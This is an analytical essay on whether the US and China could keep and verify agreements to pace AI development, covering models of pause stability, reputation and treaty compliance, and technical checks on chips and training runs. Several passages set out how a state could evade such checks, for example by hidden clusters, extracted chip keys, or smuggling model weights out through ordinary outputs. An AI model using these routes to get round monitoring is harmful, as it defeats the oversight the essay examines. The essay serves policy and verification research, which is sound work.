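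A fairly low chance of detection can be enough to deter cheating. If a country gets 2.5 from complying, 3.2 from cheating undetected, and 1.0 from being caught in time, a 32% chance of timely discovery is just enough, because cheating then also yields 2.5 on average. But a government that cheated anyway, through miscalculation or desperation, would succeed about two times in three.

Discovery is "in time" if it comes before the follower catches up with the paused leader. A secret programme begun at the start of the pause would take 12 months to catch up. Much of the follower's progress comes from the leader's ideas, and it has fewer of these left to draw on as the gap closes. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, with compute doubling every six months, so a secret programme that begins later runs faster. One begun after a year would catch up in 8.6 months, and one begun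 after two years would take 5.7 months, even though the visible gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed.

A shorter catch-up time requires more intensive monitoring, which costs more. After month 18.9, the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs more than either country gains by pausing instead of racing, so neither would pay for it. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents an agreement from starting. If the honest country needs two months to restart its programme, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9.

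The limit also comes sooner when the two countries have similar amounts of compute. A follower with as much compute as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and no agreement with it could begin at the original monitoring cost. A pause would therefore become harder to sustain as China's access to chips improves, even if Chinese models remained just as far behind.

These dates are illustrative, since Gan chose the payoffs and the model treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation, a leader that was overtaken would still reach the most advanced stage of AI first after restarting on schedule. If only that final stage mattered, a secret advance by the follower would not be decisive. The shrinking catch-up time is a more robust result, because it requires only that chips keep accumulating while models do not improve. It suggests that a long pause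 should limit new data centres as well as training runs.

Gan also found that fear of AI can weaken an agreement. If an open race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, as the scenario estimates, the leader in the model would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach by racing. Its threat to restart is then not believable, and no amount of inspection deters the follower. After about six months, safety research has made racing less dangerous and the threat believable, and cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Governments that publicise the dangers of a race to justify an agreement may therefore also be telling their rivals that they won't respond to cheating.

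*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges the stability of an agreement by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. States in an agreement based on verification might find it easy to defect suddenly, but they would struggle to build a large lead beforehand. The paper concludes that such an agreement would probably be more stable, provided that the verification works.

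*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more pessimistic. It scores a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a number that measures how intense the rivalry is. Because safety work slows progress, each country in the model cuts it to the minimum. This result is close to an assumption, since the score doesn't include safety. An equal slowdown by both countries raises their scores only if the multiplier is above 1. If each gives up one unit of capability, each gains half a unit of security when the multiplier is 1.5, but loses half a unit when it is 0.5. Two mild rivals would therefore need another reason to slow down together, such as a shared fear of losing control.

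### Reputation

A government considering cheating might fear its rival's response, and it might also fear that other governments would become less willing to deal with it. David Kreps and Robert Wilson, in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982), explained how concern for reputation can shape behaviour even when the parties know when their dealings will end.

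The starting point was a puzzle about a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of ten towns, one town after another. Fighting a competitor costs the store more than sharing the town. In the tenth town the store will share, because there are no later competitors to deter. Fighting in the ninth town therefore can't deter the tenth competitor, so the store will share there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, back to the first.

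The reasoning fails if competitors think there is a small chance that the store will always fight. An ordinary store then gains by fighting early, so that competitors take it for one that always fights. Suppose a competitor would gain as much from sharing a town as it would lose in a fight. In Kreps and Wilson's model, it will stay out of the last town only if it thinks there is a better than 50% chance that the store will always fight. With ten towns left, a chance of about 0.1% is enough to keep it out.

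A government that places no special value on honesty can still have a reason to keep its promises while it expects many valuable agreements ahead, because it needs a good reputation to secure them. That reason weakens as fewer such agreements remain. A leader who expects one country to win the AI race within two years has little use for a good reputation after that.

Andrew Guzman's *How International Law Works* (2008) treats reputation as central to why states obey international law. When a state breaks an agreement, the other party may stop complying (reciprocity), punish the state at some loss to itself (retaliation), or trust it less in future, as other states may too (reputation). Opinio Juris' *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008) notes that Guzman considered reciprocity and retaliation weak tools in agreements among many states. Reciprocity suits an agreement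 between the United States and China, because each can hurt the other by resuming training. In an agreement among 30 countries, a country that resumed training to punish one cheat would also harm the 28 that had complied.

Reputation would have to do more to hold states to their promises there, and Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, doubted that it could. The same state is often reliable in one field and unreliable in another, whereas a state with a single reputation would comply about equally well with all its agreements. They argued that a breach should damage trust only in agreements whose costs rise and fall for similar reasons and that the state values no more than the one it broke.

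If China bought less American farm produce than it had promised because domestic demand was weak, that would be poor evidence about whether it would keep a limit on AI training, because how hard that limit is to keep depends on competition in technology. Skipping the planned AI dialogue would also be weak evidence if Beijing valued the training limit much more than the dialogue. A secret breach of the training limit would be stronger evidence about China's other AI promises, because a government that broke such a valuable commitment under competitive pressure would probably break lesser ones too. Downs and Jones also expected powerful states to benefit most from other states' concern for their reputations, because states value their relationships with powerful partners most and so are less likely to break agreements with them.

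*Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* accepts that losing access to future treaties may be too small a penalty when national security is at stake. It proposes a further penalty, in which a violation becomes a focal point for other states to recognise the violator as a threat. For example, a secret military AI programme could give wary neighbours a common reason to arm or form an alliance.

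Changes of government weaken reputation further. Research has found that leaders acquire their own international reputations through their conduct abroad, and Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that leaders' choices at home may matter as much. If trust rests partly on a particular leader, some of it is lost when that leader leaves office. Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029. Gan discusses a plan in which the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040, a period that includes the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. China's leaders will remember that an American president withdrew from a nuclear deal with Iran that his predecessor had made.

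### Do states comply because they promised?

Scholars disagree about how to read the historical record, which might seem a better guide than models. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, presumed that states tend to keep their agreements, but did not claim to have measured this. Nobody could say, for instance, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Chayes and Chayes thought the presumption plausible because officials save effort by following an established rule, and because a long negotiation gives each government a chance to fit the treaty to its interests.

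In their view, governments often break commitments for reasons other than a decision to cheat. The terms may be vague, the government may lack the capacity to carry them out, or circumstances may have changed. The remedy is then clearer rules, technical help and consultation. This could easily apply to AI. A government might breach a training limit because a company started a large run without telling officials, and the other party would gain more from helping to fix the reporting system than from resuming the race.

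Countries can also comply with an agreement that fails. Chayes and Chayes pointed out that members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Two countries could likewise obey a generous limit on compute while more efficient training methods made the limit irrelevant.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance was generally good but argued that this may mean only that states avoid agreements that would require them to change course. They compared states to school orchestras that have lost most of their rehearsals and make few mistakes because they now play easier pieces.

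Downs and colleagues called the size of that change the depth of cooperation, and used a model of tariffs to show why deeper cooperation needs stronger enforcement. In the model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to support a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%, because deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefits of the treaty.

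Their examples from arms control fit this pattern. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based missile launchers near its existing level, and the second allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50% to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required more, and countries cheated on it seriously. It allowed navies to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American conversions came closer to 36,000, and Japan broke the rules repeatedly and often in secret. Vague terms explain some of these breaches, but not the overweight carriers, since the treaty stated the weight limit.

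The nuclear reductions that began in the late 1980s are harder for them to explain, because the cuts were deep and the treaties had little formal enforcement. They replied that the Soviet system, whose behaviour supplied the baseline, no longer existed. That answer is reasonable for treaties that took effect as the Soviet Union fell apart, but less so for the intermediate-range missile treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987.

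### What the IMF data show

In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) tried to measure whether a legal commitment changes behaviour. Countries that accept Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Simmons compared countries that had and hadn't accepted this obligation, using about 3,100 yearly observations from 133 countries between 1967 and 1997 and allowing for growth, reserves, the balance of payments and other economic pressures.

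An otherwise typical country had an 87% chance of imposing restrictions without the commitment and a 69% chance with it. The gap peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country last had restrictions, and almost disappeared by the sixth year. Because the IMF rarely punished breaches, Simmons attributed the effect to governments' concern for their reputation with investors.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data to ask whether the signatories had been different all along. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before signature. In those years they already behaved much like countries that had signed.

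To separate the effect of signing from the reasons for signing, von Stein estimated three linked equations, which predicted whether a country would sign, whether a signatory would impose restrictions, and whether a non-signatory would. Linking the equations adjusted for unmeasured influences, such as a government's conversion to liberal economic policy. These influences accounted for between 31% and 95% of the effect that the standard method had attributed to the treaty. Signatories were still 13% less likely to impose restrictions in the first year after lifting them, but after that the commitment made almost no difference.

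Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They matched signatories with similar non-signatories and still found an effect. Matching can't remove unmeasured differences between countries, and von Stein's method depends on assumptions about them. The safest reading is that much of the apparent effect came from which countries chose to sign, and that the promise itself probably helped most when a policy was new and fragile.

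Even that modest effect may not carry over to AI. Importers notice when a government blocks their payments, but people outside a data centre may not notice a secret training run. An AI agreement would lack the market pressure that Simmons credited for compliance.

The IMF usually encouraged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions. By von Stein's account, the difficulty of doing so kept out countries that were likely to cheat. Negotiators of an AI agreement could copy this by requiring each party to declare its large data centres and admit inspectors before it joins. The dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September had no such precondition. Taking part in them also requires little change in behaviour, so even perfect attendance at meetings would be almost no evidence that either government would obey a limit on training.

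### Designing a promise that both sides would keep

Negotiators can change the incentives by how they structure an agreement. Schelling suggested dividing a large promise into small ones. If two people each promise to give a million dollars to charity if the other does the same, either may be tempted to hold back. If they take turns giving small amounts, each can test the other's good faith while risking little money.

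Two governments could open their data centres to inspectors a few at a time. Suppose the plan has ten steps, every step is worth 3 to each side if both comply, and a side that cheats gains an extra 2 at that step. Cheating at the first step gains 2 but forfeits nine later steps worth 27. Cheating at the tenth gains 2 and forfeits nothing, so both sides need a benefit that continues after the last step. Small steps are also slow. Ten quarterly steps take two and a half years, longer than the 18.9 months that the pause could last in Gan's main example. A government that complies with the early steps shows only that it will make small sacrifices. In the tariff model, the retaliation that supports a 5% cut would not support a 30% cut.

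A second approach is to give each party benefits that it loses if it breaks its promise. Suppose an agreement gives each state an extra 2 a month until its rival discovers that it has cheated. In the repeated game, the fraction falls from 2/4 to 2/6, and the longest tolerable detection lag rises from six months to ten.

Access to advanced chips is a risky incentive because chips already delivered would help the buyer catch up faster after a breach. Joint safety research looks better. In Gan's model, a verified commitment by the follower to match the leader's safety work extends cooperation from month 18.9 to month 25.5, because it makes compliance less risky. This assumes that safety research doesn't also improve capabilities, which would be hard to guarantee in practice. Large penalties of any kind discourage honest states from joining if inspectors sometimes make mistakes.

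An exit clause can make governments more willing to sign, because it offers a lawful way out if circumstances change. It can also lead a government that would otherwise cheat in secret to withdraw openly. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required six months' notice of withdrawal, which the United States gave in December 2001 before leaving in June 2002. If inspections continue during the notice period, the other side gets a better warning than a detection system could provide.

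For AI, the length of the notice period is hard to choose. A state could spend six months preparing data, chips and staff, then begin training at full speed on the day it left. A follower that did this two years into Gan's pause would catch up less than six months after leaving. A longer notice period would give the other side more time to prepare, but would also make secret cheating more attractive to a government that wanted to leave quickly.

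Domestic law can bind the companies that train the models and let courts and employees help with enforcement. Downs and colleagues noted that as European integration deepened, member states strengthened the European Court of Justice, and European law became part of their domestic law. An American statute could require a licence for very large training runs. But Congress might take years to pass it, and a later Congress could repeal it, even if that put the United States in breach of a treaty.

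A Chinese statute would offer less reassurance, because China's courts answer to the Communist Party. Simmons found that countries with a strong rule of law (one standard deviation above the average) were 45 percentage points less likely to break the IMF commitment than countries with a weak one (one standard deviation below). Democracy made little difference by itself. If the same holds for AI, matching laws would bind the United States more tightly than China, and American negotiators would have reason to ask for something else in return, such as wider access for inspectors in China.

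## Checking promises about AI chips, training and models

Inspectors can test a promise not to carry out training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations outside declared sites (an operation is a single addition or multiplication). To do so, they need to know where the sites are, how many chips each one holds and what those chips have been used for. They couldn't test a vaguer promise, such as one to "develop AI safely", because two governments could disagree about whether a model was safe.

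A numerical limit on a training run is only a proxy for the danger that worries governments. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that confirming a training run stayed under a limit does not show that the limit makes anyone safer.

The wording also has to specify what counts towards the limit. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a US bill from Representative Lori Trahan's office, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and counts any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning towards the total. Without that clause, a developer could keep each stage of training under the limit while the total went well past it.

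Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* suggests two other promises that inspectors could test. One is that certain chips only run finished models (known as inference) and never train new ones. The other is that the model a company uses for its own research has passed agreed tests. For any such promise, inspectors have to check that declared work matches the operator's description and obeys the rules. They also have to check that nobody is doing undeclared work at known or hidden sites.

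### What a threshold means in chips and days

Researchers often measure computing capacity in H100s, after a widely used Nvidia chip. An H100 can perform at most 9.89×10¹⁴ operations a second at the usual 16-bit precision, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If each chip sustains 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of the maximum, then 10,000 of them perform 4×10¹⁸ a second, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.5×10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days.

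The last column of the table shows how long the same chips would need to train an equally capable model after two years of improvements in algorithms. It uses an estimate from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year.

| Chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations | Equal to today's 10²⁶ model, two years later |
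|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 7.9 years | 322 days |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 289 days | 32 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 3 days |

Faster chips make a threshold harder to enforce, and better algorithms let developers train more capable models without crossing it. Doubling chip speed halves the number of chips needed for a forbidden run, so inspectors have to look for smaller sites, but 10²⁶ operations still produce the same model. After two years of algorithmic progress at the estimated rate, a run just under the limit would produce a model that would take 9×10²⁶ operations today. If chips also doubled in speed over those two years, about 560 of them could produce in 289 days a model that now takes 10,000 chips the same time.

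Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, roughly two years of average progress. A treaty that sets a fixed number therefore needs a procedure for lowering it quickly.

There is little agreement on where to set a limit on training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or their verification. Only four name a limit above which training would be banned, and those limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Scher and Abecassis's group chose the lowest limit because nobody knows what size of run is dangerous.

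### Finding the chips

Chip production is the easiest stage to watch because few firms are involved. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines needed to produce them, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Governments could begin with the sales records that distributors already keep, then log each new chip from the factory to the data centre.

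Production records don't locate chips that are already in use, and they miss any factory outside the scheme, a growing concern as China builds its own supply chain. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If those were all as fast as H100s and gathered in one place, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in three days.

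The next step is a baseline declaration, the first list of sites and equipment that a party hands over for inspectors to check. Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would list the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update the register every 90 days. This needs laws and paperwork but no new technology. The declaration makes cheating easier to prove even if a dishonest government leaves sites out, because an unlisted cluster is itself a breach and inspectors don't have to show what its chips were computing.

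States can look for unlisted sites with their own satellites, sensors and intelligence (known as national technical means), which need no help from the other side. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or chillers that look too large for its building of about 2,000 square metres. In one test, software that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container.

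Electricity records can reveal a data centre's high, steady load, but only if the local utility cooperates. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. Both methods are available now and work best above 10,000 chips. But that figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

On-site inspectors can count chips, check serial numbers against the register, and install cameras so that no chips leave unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that such inspections could start immediately if governments allowed access. But counting chips does not show what they have been computing.

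Remote location checks could reduce the need for visits. Several servers send a chip a query and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, but a capable state might extract the key and have another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher's group cites an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip security that could withstand a state that feared getting caught, though weaker versions could be available in months. Location checks also can't find unregistered chips.

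### Fixing a record without revealing it

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips have been used for. The logs that would show this contain trade secrets and possibly state secrets, so most proposals rely on cryptographic commitments.

A commitment is a short string of characters that a hash function calculates from a record. Changing one letter of the record produces a completely different string. In practice, nobody can work out the record from the string or find a second record that gives the same string.

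Suppose a data centre keeps a record of each of 1,000 computing jobs. The operator adds a long random number to each record, so that nobody can discover the contents by guessing, and calculates a string from the two together. It gives the 1,000 strings to the inspectors and keeps the records. Six months later, the inspectors ask to see job 417. The operator hands over that record and its random number, keeping the other 999 records secret, and the inspectors recalculate the string. If it matches the one they hold, the record has not changed since the operator committed to it.

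The operator could hand over just one string at the start by hashing the 1,000 strings in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one was left. To prove later that job 417 was in the original set, it would reveal that job's record and about ten of the intermediate strings.

A commitment proves that a record hasn't changed, but the record may have been false from the start. An operator could log a forbidden training run as customer service and commit to that entry. Inspectors therefore want the commitments to come from equipment that the operator doesn't control, and they want to check some of the records against the computing work they describe.

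### Finding out what the chips did

One way to get trustworthy strings is to compute them from network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would monitor every cable connecting a data centre to the outside world and commit to all the traffic. Inspectors would receive only the strings. They would later choose some at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data inside a secure facility, which would check it against the declared work. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of including at least one false record, regardless of the total traffic.

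The design uses passive splitters in the optical fibre to give each government a copy of the data the other's equipment sends. Each can then check the data independently, without having to trust the other's processors.

The device would make it hard to get the results of a secret computation out of the building, but it would not stop the computation. It works only if no other communication route exists, which someone would have to check physically. Some information could also leak through a model's ordinary answers, enough in the worst case to carry a large model out within days. The device has not been built yet. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Similar equipment built for other purposes already reaches that speed, and Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration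 in a few months.

Inspectors could also infer what a chip is doing from outside signs such as its power use. Training and inference often look different, and they are easier to tell apart if the operator first lets inspectors watch some known jobs. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such inferences would hold up against a state that tried to disguise its work. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for instance, could have fast internal links but only a slow link to other groups. The slow link could send out text but could not carry the constant exchange of data needed to train a large model across many groups. This limit would require only minor changes to existing technology, but new training methods that exchange less data would weaken it.

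A more direct test is to repeat some of the declared work. Inspectors can load a saved snapshot of the model, repeat a short stretch of training on the same data, and compare the result with the next snapshot. Repeating the whole training run would not show whether the declaration was true, even if inspectors could afford it. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that training starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same procedure end in different but equally valid models.

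Even then, the numbers may not match exactly, because different chips and software round them differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method that accepts results within a set tolerance. *OVIG* (2026) describes another, which compares gradients, the adjustments that training makes to a model, and sets the tolerance by experiment. False records can pass if the tolerance is too wide, and honest operators can fail if it is too narrow. A zero-knowledge proof would let an operator prove mathematically, without showing its data, that it had followed the declared procedure, but such proofs still require too much computation for routine use on large models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates snapshot-based checks of training as still needing research and development.

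Repeated sampling is more effective when inspectors also know a site's total capacity. At the rate used above, a site with 10,000 chips can perform 3.1×10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If inspectors confirm the operator's account of 95% of that, the remaining 5% is about 1.6×10²⁴ operations. This is far too little for a secret training run of 10²⁶ operations, but enough to break a limit of 10²⁴. Sixteen such sites would leave about 10²⁶ operations unconfirmed in a year, so inspectors also have to keep a running total of these for the whole country.

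Many newer chips can also report which software they are running. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips have a feature called confidential computing, which lets a chip sign a statement identifying its software while keeping the data private. Harack considers this good enough for checks on commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. A more ambitious proposal would block a large training run until every party had signed its approval. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype of this, and the designers would still have to decide what happens when one party doesn't answer.

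Several of these methods need somewhere to examine the secret data. The usual proposal is a neutral data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard. The operator would bring its records, and the centre's computers would check them against the earlier commitments and run the agreed tests. The inspectors would see only the results. The tests may also need to be kept secret, because a test of whether a model can help design a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge, and an operator who knew the questions in advance could train its model to pass. No such centre exists, and Scher and Thiergart call this kind of mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

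### Testing models and protecting informants

An agreement could also set rules for finished models, such as a ban on releasing any that fail agreed safety tests. Inspectors would have to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use. They can do this with a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, if trusted equipment confirms which weights the company is running.

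Harack describes a recent demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected test code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. It showed that two sides can run a joint test without revealing their data to each other. But these were willing partners, so it showed little about how the method would withstand a hostile state.

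The tests themselves are a bigger problem, because a certificate can prove that a model passed a test but not that the test would have revealed the danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*, an update of Scher and Thiergart's survey, says that in 2026 AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

Protected whistleblowers can report things that no instrument would detect, including a project's purpose. Governments could set up a programme now, with a secure way to report, rewards and an offer of asylum. Its value depends heavily on how many people know the secret. If each person on a forbidden project has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reports is 87% with 200 people but 18% with 20. A state can also pick loyal staff and watch them closely, so these figures are probably too high for the projects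 that matter most. Interviews with staff have a similar weakness, since they depend on catching a lie.

### Three assessments of what is possible

The most detailed assessments differ on how soon governments could verify limits on AI training. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) asked which kinds of agreement governments could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made verification hard by assuming that developers could spread training across many small sites, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that the rules might cover even secret government work.

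Under those assumptions, they found that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of work. They found that agreements to detect and respond to computing emergencies could not be verified today but might be in five years. This means that neither the US nor China could tell whether the other was reporting every serious incident through their incident channel. Agreements to pool resources, by contrast, are already verifiable.

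| | Main question | Limits on training today | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Which agreements can states verify? | Not verifiable | New monitoring hardware and a neutral data centre |
| Scher and Thiergart | Which methods could check three example goals? | Difficult, but close physical access can replace some missing technology | Years of research on most methods |
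| Scher and colleagues | What would a treaty to prevent superintelligence contain? | Verifiable with inspectors on site | American and Chinese consent to constant inspection |

The last two rows share a lead author, Aaron Scher, and both come from MIRI, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, so they are not independent opinions.

The treaty draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, given at the site before the run began. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The same formula that gave 289 days explains the limit of 16 H100s for unregistered clusters. Running at lower precision and 50% of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach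 10²⁴.

The assessments disagree more about how much access governments would grant than about technology. The Oxford group looked for methods compatible with secrecy and concluded that those need several more years. The MIRI draft could be put into practice sooner because it calls for placing foreign inspectors beside the chips and shutting down whatever they can't check. Two governments that have not yet agreed who would answer an incident alert are a long way from accepting those terms. The Oxford approach seems more likely to win consent, but governments would have to start paying for the equipment well before they reached an agreement.

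Harack and colleagues expect devices attached to networks to arrive before new features inside chips. With a focused effort, the network devices might take as little as several months to design and install. New chip features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips, and might need help from manufacturers such as Nvidia and Huawei.

### The developers' request and the first prototypes

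On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, asked the US government to help build these tools (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories of their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had helped shape the wording, Axios reported.

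The statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. It does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to have a pause later but did not want one now.

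Signing required very little of the signatories, so the request is weak evidence that any of these companies would accept a limit. It matters more as a technical judgement, because the people who train the largest models were saying that nobody could yet verify a joint slowdown. The request would also make it harder for their employers to argue later that inspection tools were unnecessary.

Amodo is building a pilot system that monitors network traffic and reruns samples of the computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A startup called Lucid Computing has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, so this project is the more informative of the two. Amodo's account describes both projects as under way but gives no results. Amodo's engineers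 say they need companies and governments to tell them which promises to prioritise, because some tools work for only one kind of promise.

### Objections and replies

Hidden sites are probably the most serious problem, because every other method checks chips that inspectors already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state has deliberately concealed a site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. If training runs were limited to 10²⁶ operations, inspectors would have about nine months to find a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s before it exceeded the limit, but only a month to find one of 100,000.

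They reply that inspectors could stop the hidden stock from growing. If every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would need to look for hidden chips only when the agreement began. The hidden chips would also wear out, typically within a few years. But if algorithms kept improving threefold each year, the same hidden chips could do the work of nine times as many after two years. Tracking new chips therefore only delays the problem unless the agreement also slows research.

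Small, efficient training runs raise a similar objection. As the number of operations needed for a dangerous model falls, more sites can train one, and developers are getting better at spreading a run across several sites. The usual reply is to set the limit low and make it easy to change. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower the limit at once for 30 days if waiting posed a security risk, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. The draft also has a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models. But lower limits bring in universities and small companies, and if the limit fell far enough, ordinary computers would be powerful enough to need monitoring. Scher and his co-authors are unsure whether monitoring them is possible and consider it wrong in any case.

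Some research needs so few chips that no limit on computing would affect it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests looking for the results of such research instead. A state might discover a better training method on a small secret cluster, but it would need a large cluster to take full advantage of the method. Inspectors who review the code at large sites could notice a method that nobody had declared. They could also check the training data, for example for text written by AI if the agreement restricted its use. This is a sensible way to catch a state that brings its discovery to a monitored site, but it would miss a state that had a large hidden cluster or whose discovery made a large cluster unnecessary.

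AI systems that do research make this objection stronger. The MIRI draft assumed that running existing models would do little to advance AI, which seemed reasonable in August 2025. By June 2026, according to Nolan, Anthropic was reporting that its Claude models wrote most of the code added to its codebase. A promise that chips will only run finished models therefore guarantees much less than it once did. Inspectors would also need to know which models were running and what they were being used for. Scher's group thought this would be much harder to check than whether a new model was being trained.

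The last objection is that the monitoring equipment may be compromised. Nobody can fully examine the structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so a government can't be sure that a chip from a rival, or from a rival's supplier, reports accurate data. Harack and colleagues reply that monitoring devices don't need the most advanced chips. The two sides could make simpler ones together in older types of factory and inspect them during production.

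Baker and colleagues recommend combining six largely independent kinds of evidence: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Cheating would then require defeating all six. Network taps and sensors are less independent of each other, though, because both may send their data to the same kind of trusted computing cluster for analysis, where a hidden flaw could corrupt the results from both. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies don't depend on that equipment, so they would still be valuable even if the technical methods improved greatly.

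## Checking promises about human control of military AI

Two governments can easily promise to keep humans in control of military AI, because the promise doesn't require either to scrap a weapon, close a site or admit an inspector. Each can also say it already keeps humans in control. A US defence official, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, said American forces ensure a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

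A promise of human control is very hard to check because the same weapon can often work with or without human approval. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can find targets, track them and carry out a whole mission by themselves. But according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a human operator reportedly still decides whether each attack goes ahead. A software update could remove that step without changing anything visible to a satellite or a visiting inspector. Even an inspector who read the software could not be sure the drone was still running it the next day.

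Weapons also lack most of the features that make data centres checkable. They move around, there can be thousands of them, and a rival who inspected their software would learn how to defeat them. Harack and colleagues rated the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. They expected rules on data centres to be verifiable by then.

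### Four meanings of human control

"Human control" can refer to at least four different promises.

| What a person does | What would breach the promise | A case that is hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Decides on any use of nuclear weapons | Building a system that can issue a valid launch order by itself | A president has six minutes to decide and only a machine's warning to go on |
| Approves each strike | A weapon attacks a target that nobody approved | An officer approves an attack on a formation of tanks, which then scatters |
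| Supervises the weapon and can stop it | A weapon attacks when its operator had no way to stop it | The operator has a stop button but only three seconds to use it |
| Sets limits beforehand | A weapon attacks outside the area, period or type of target it was given | The limits are so wide that they exclude almost nothing |

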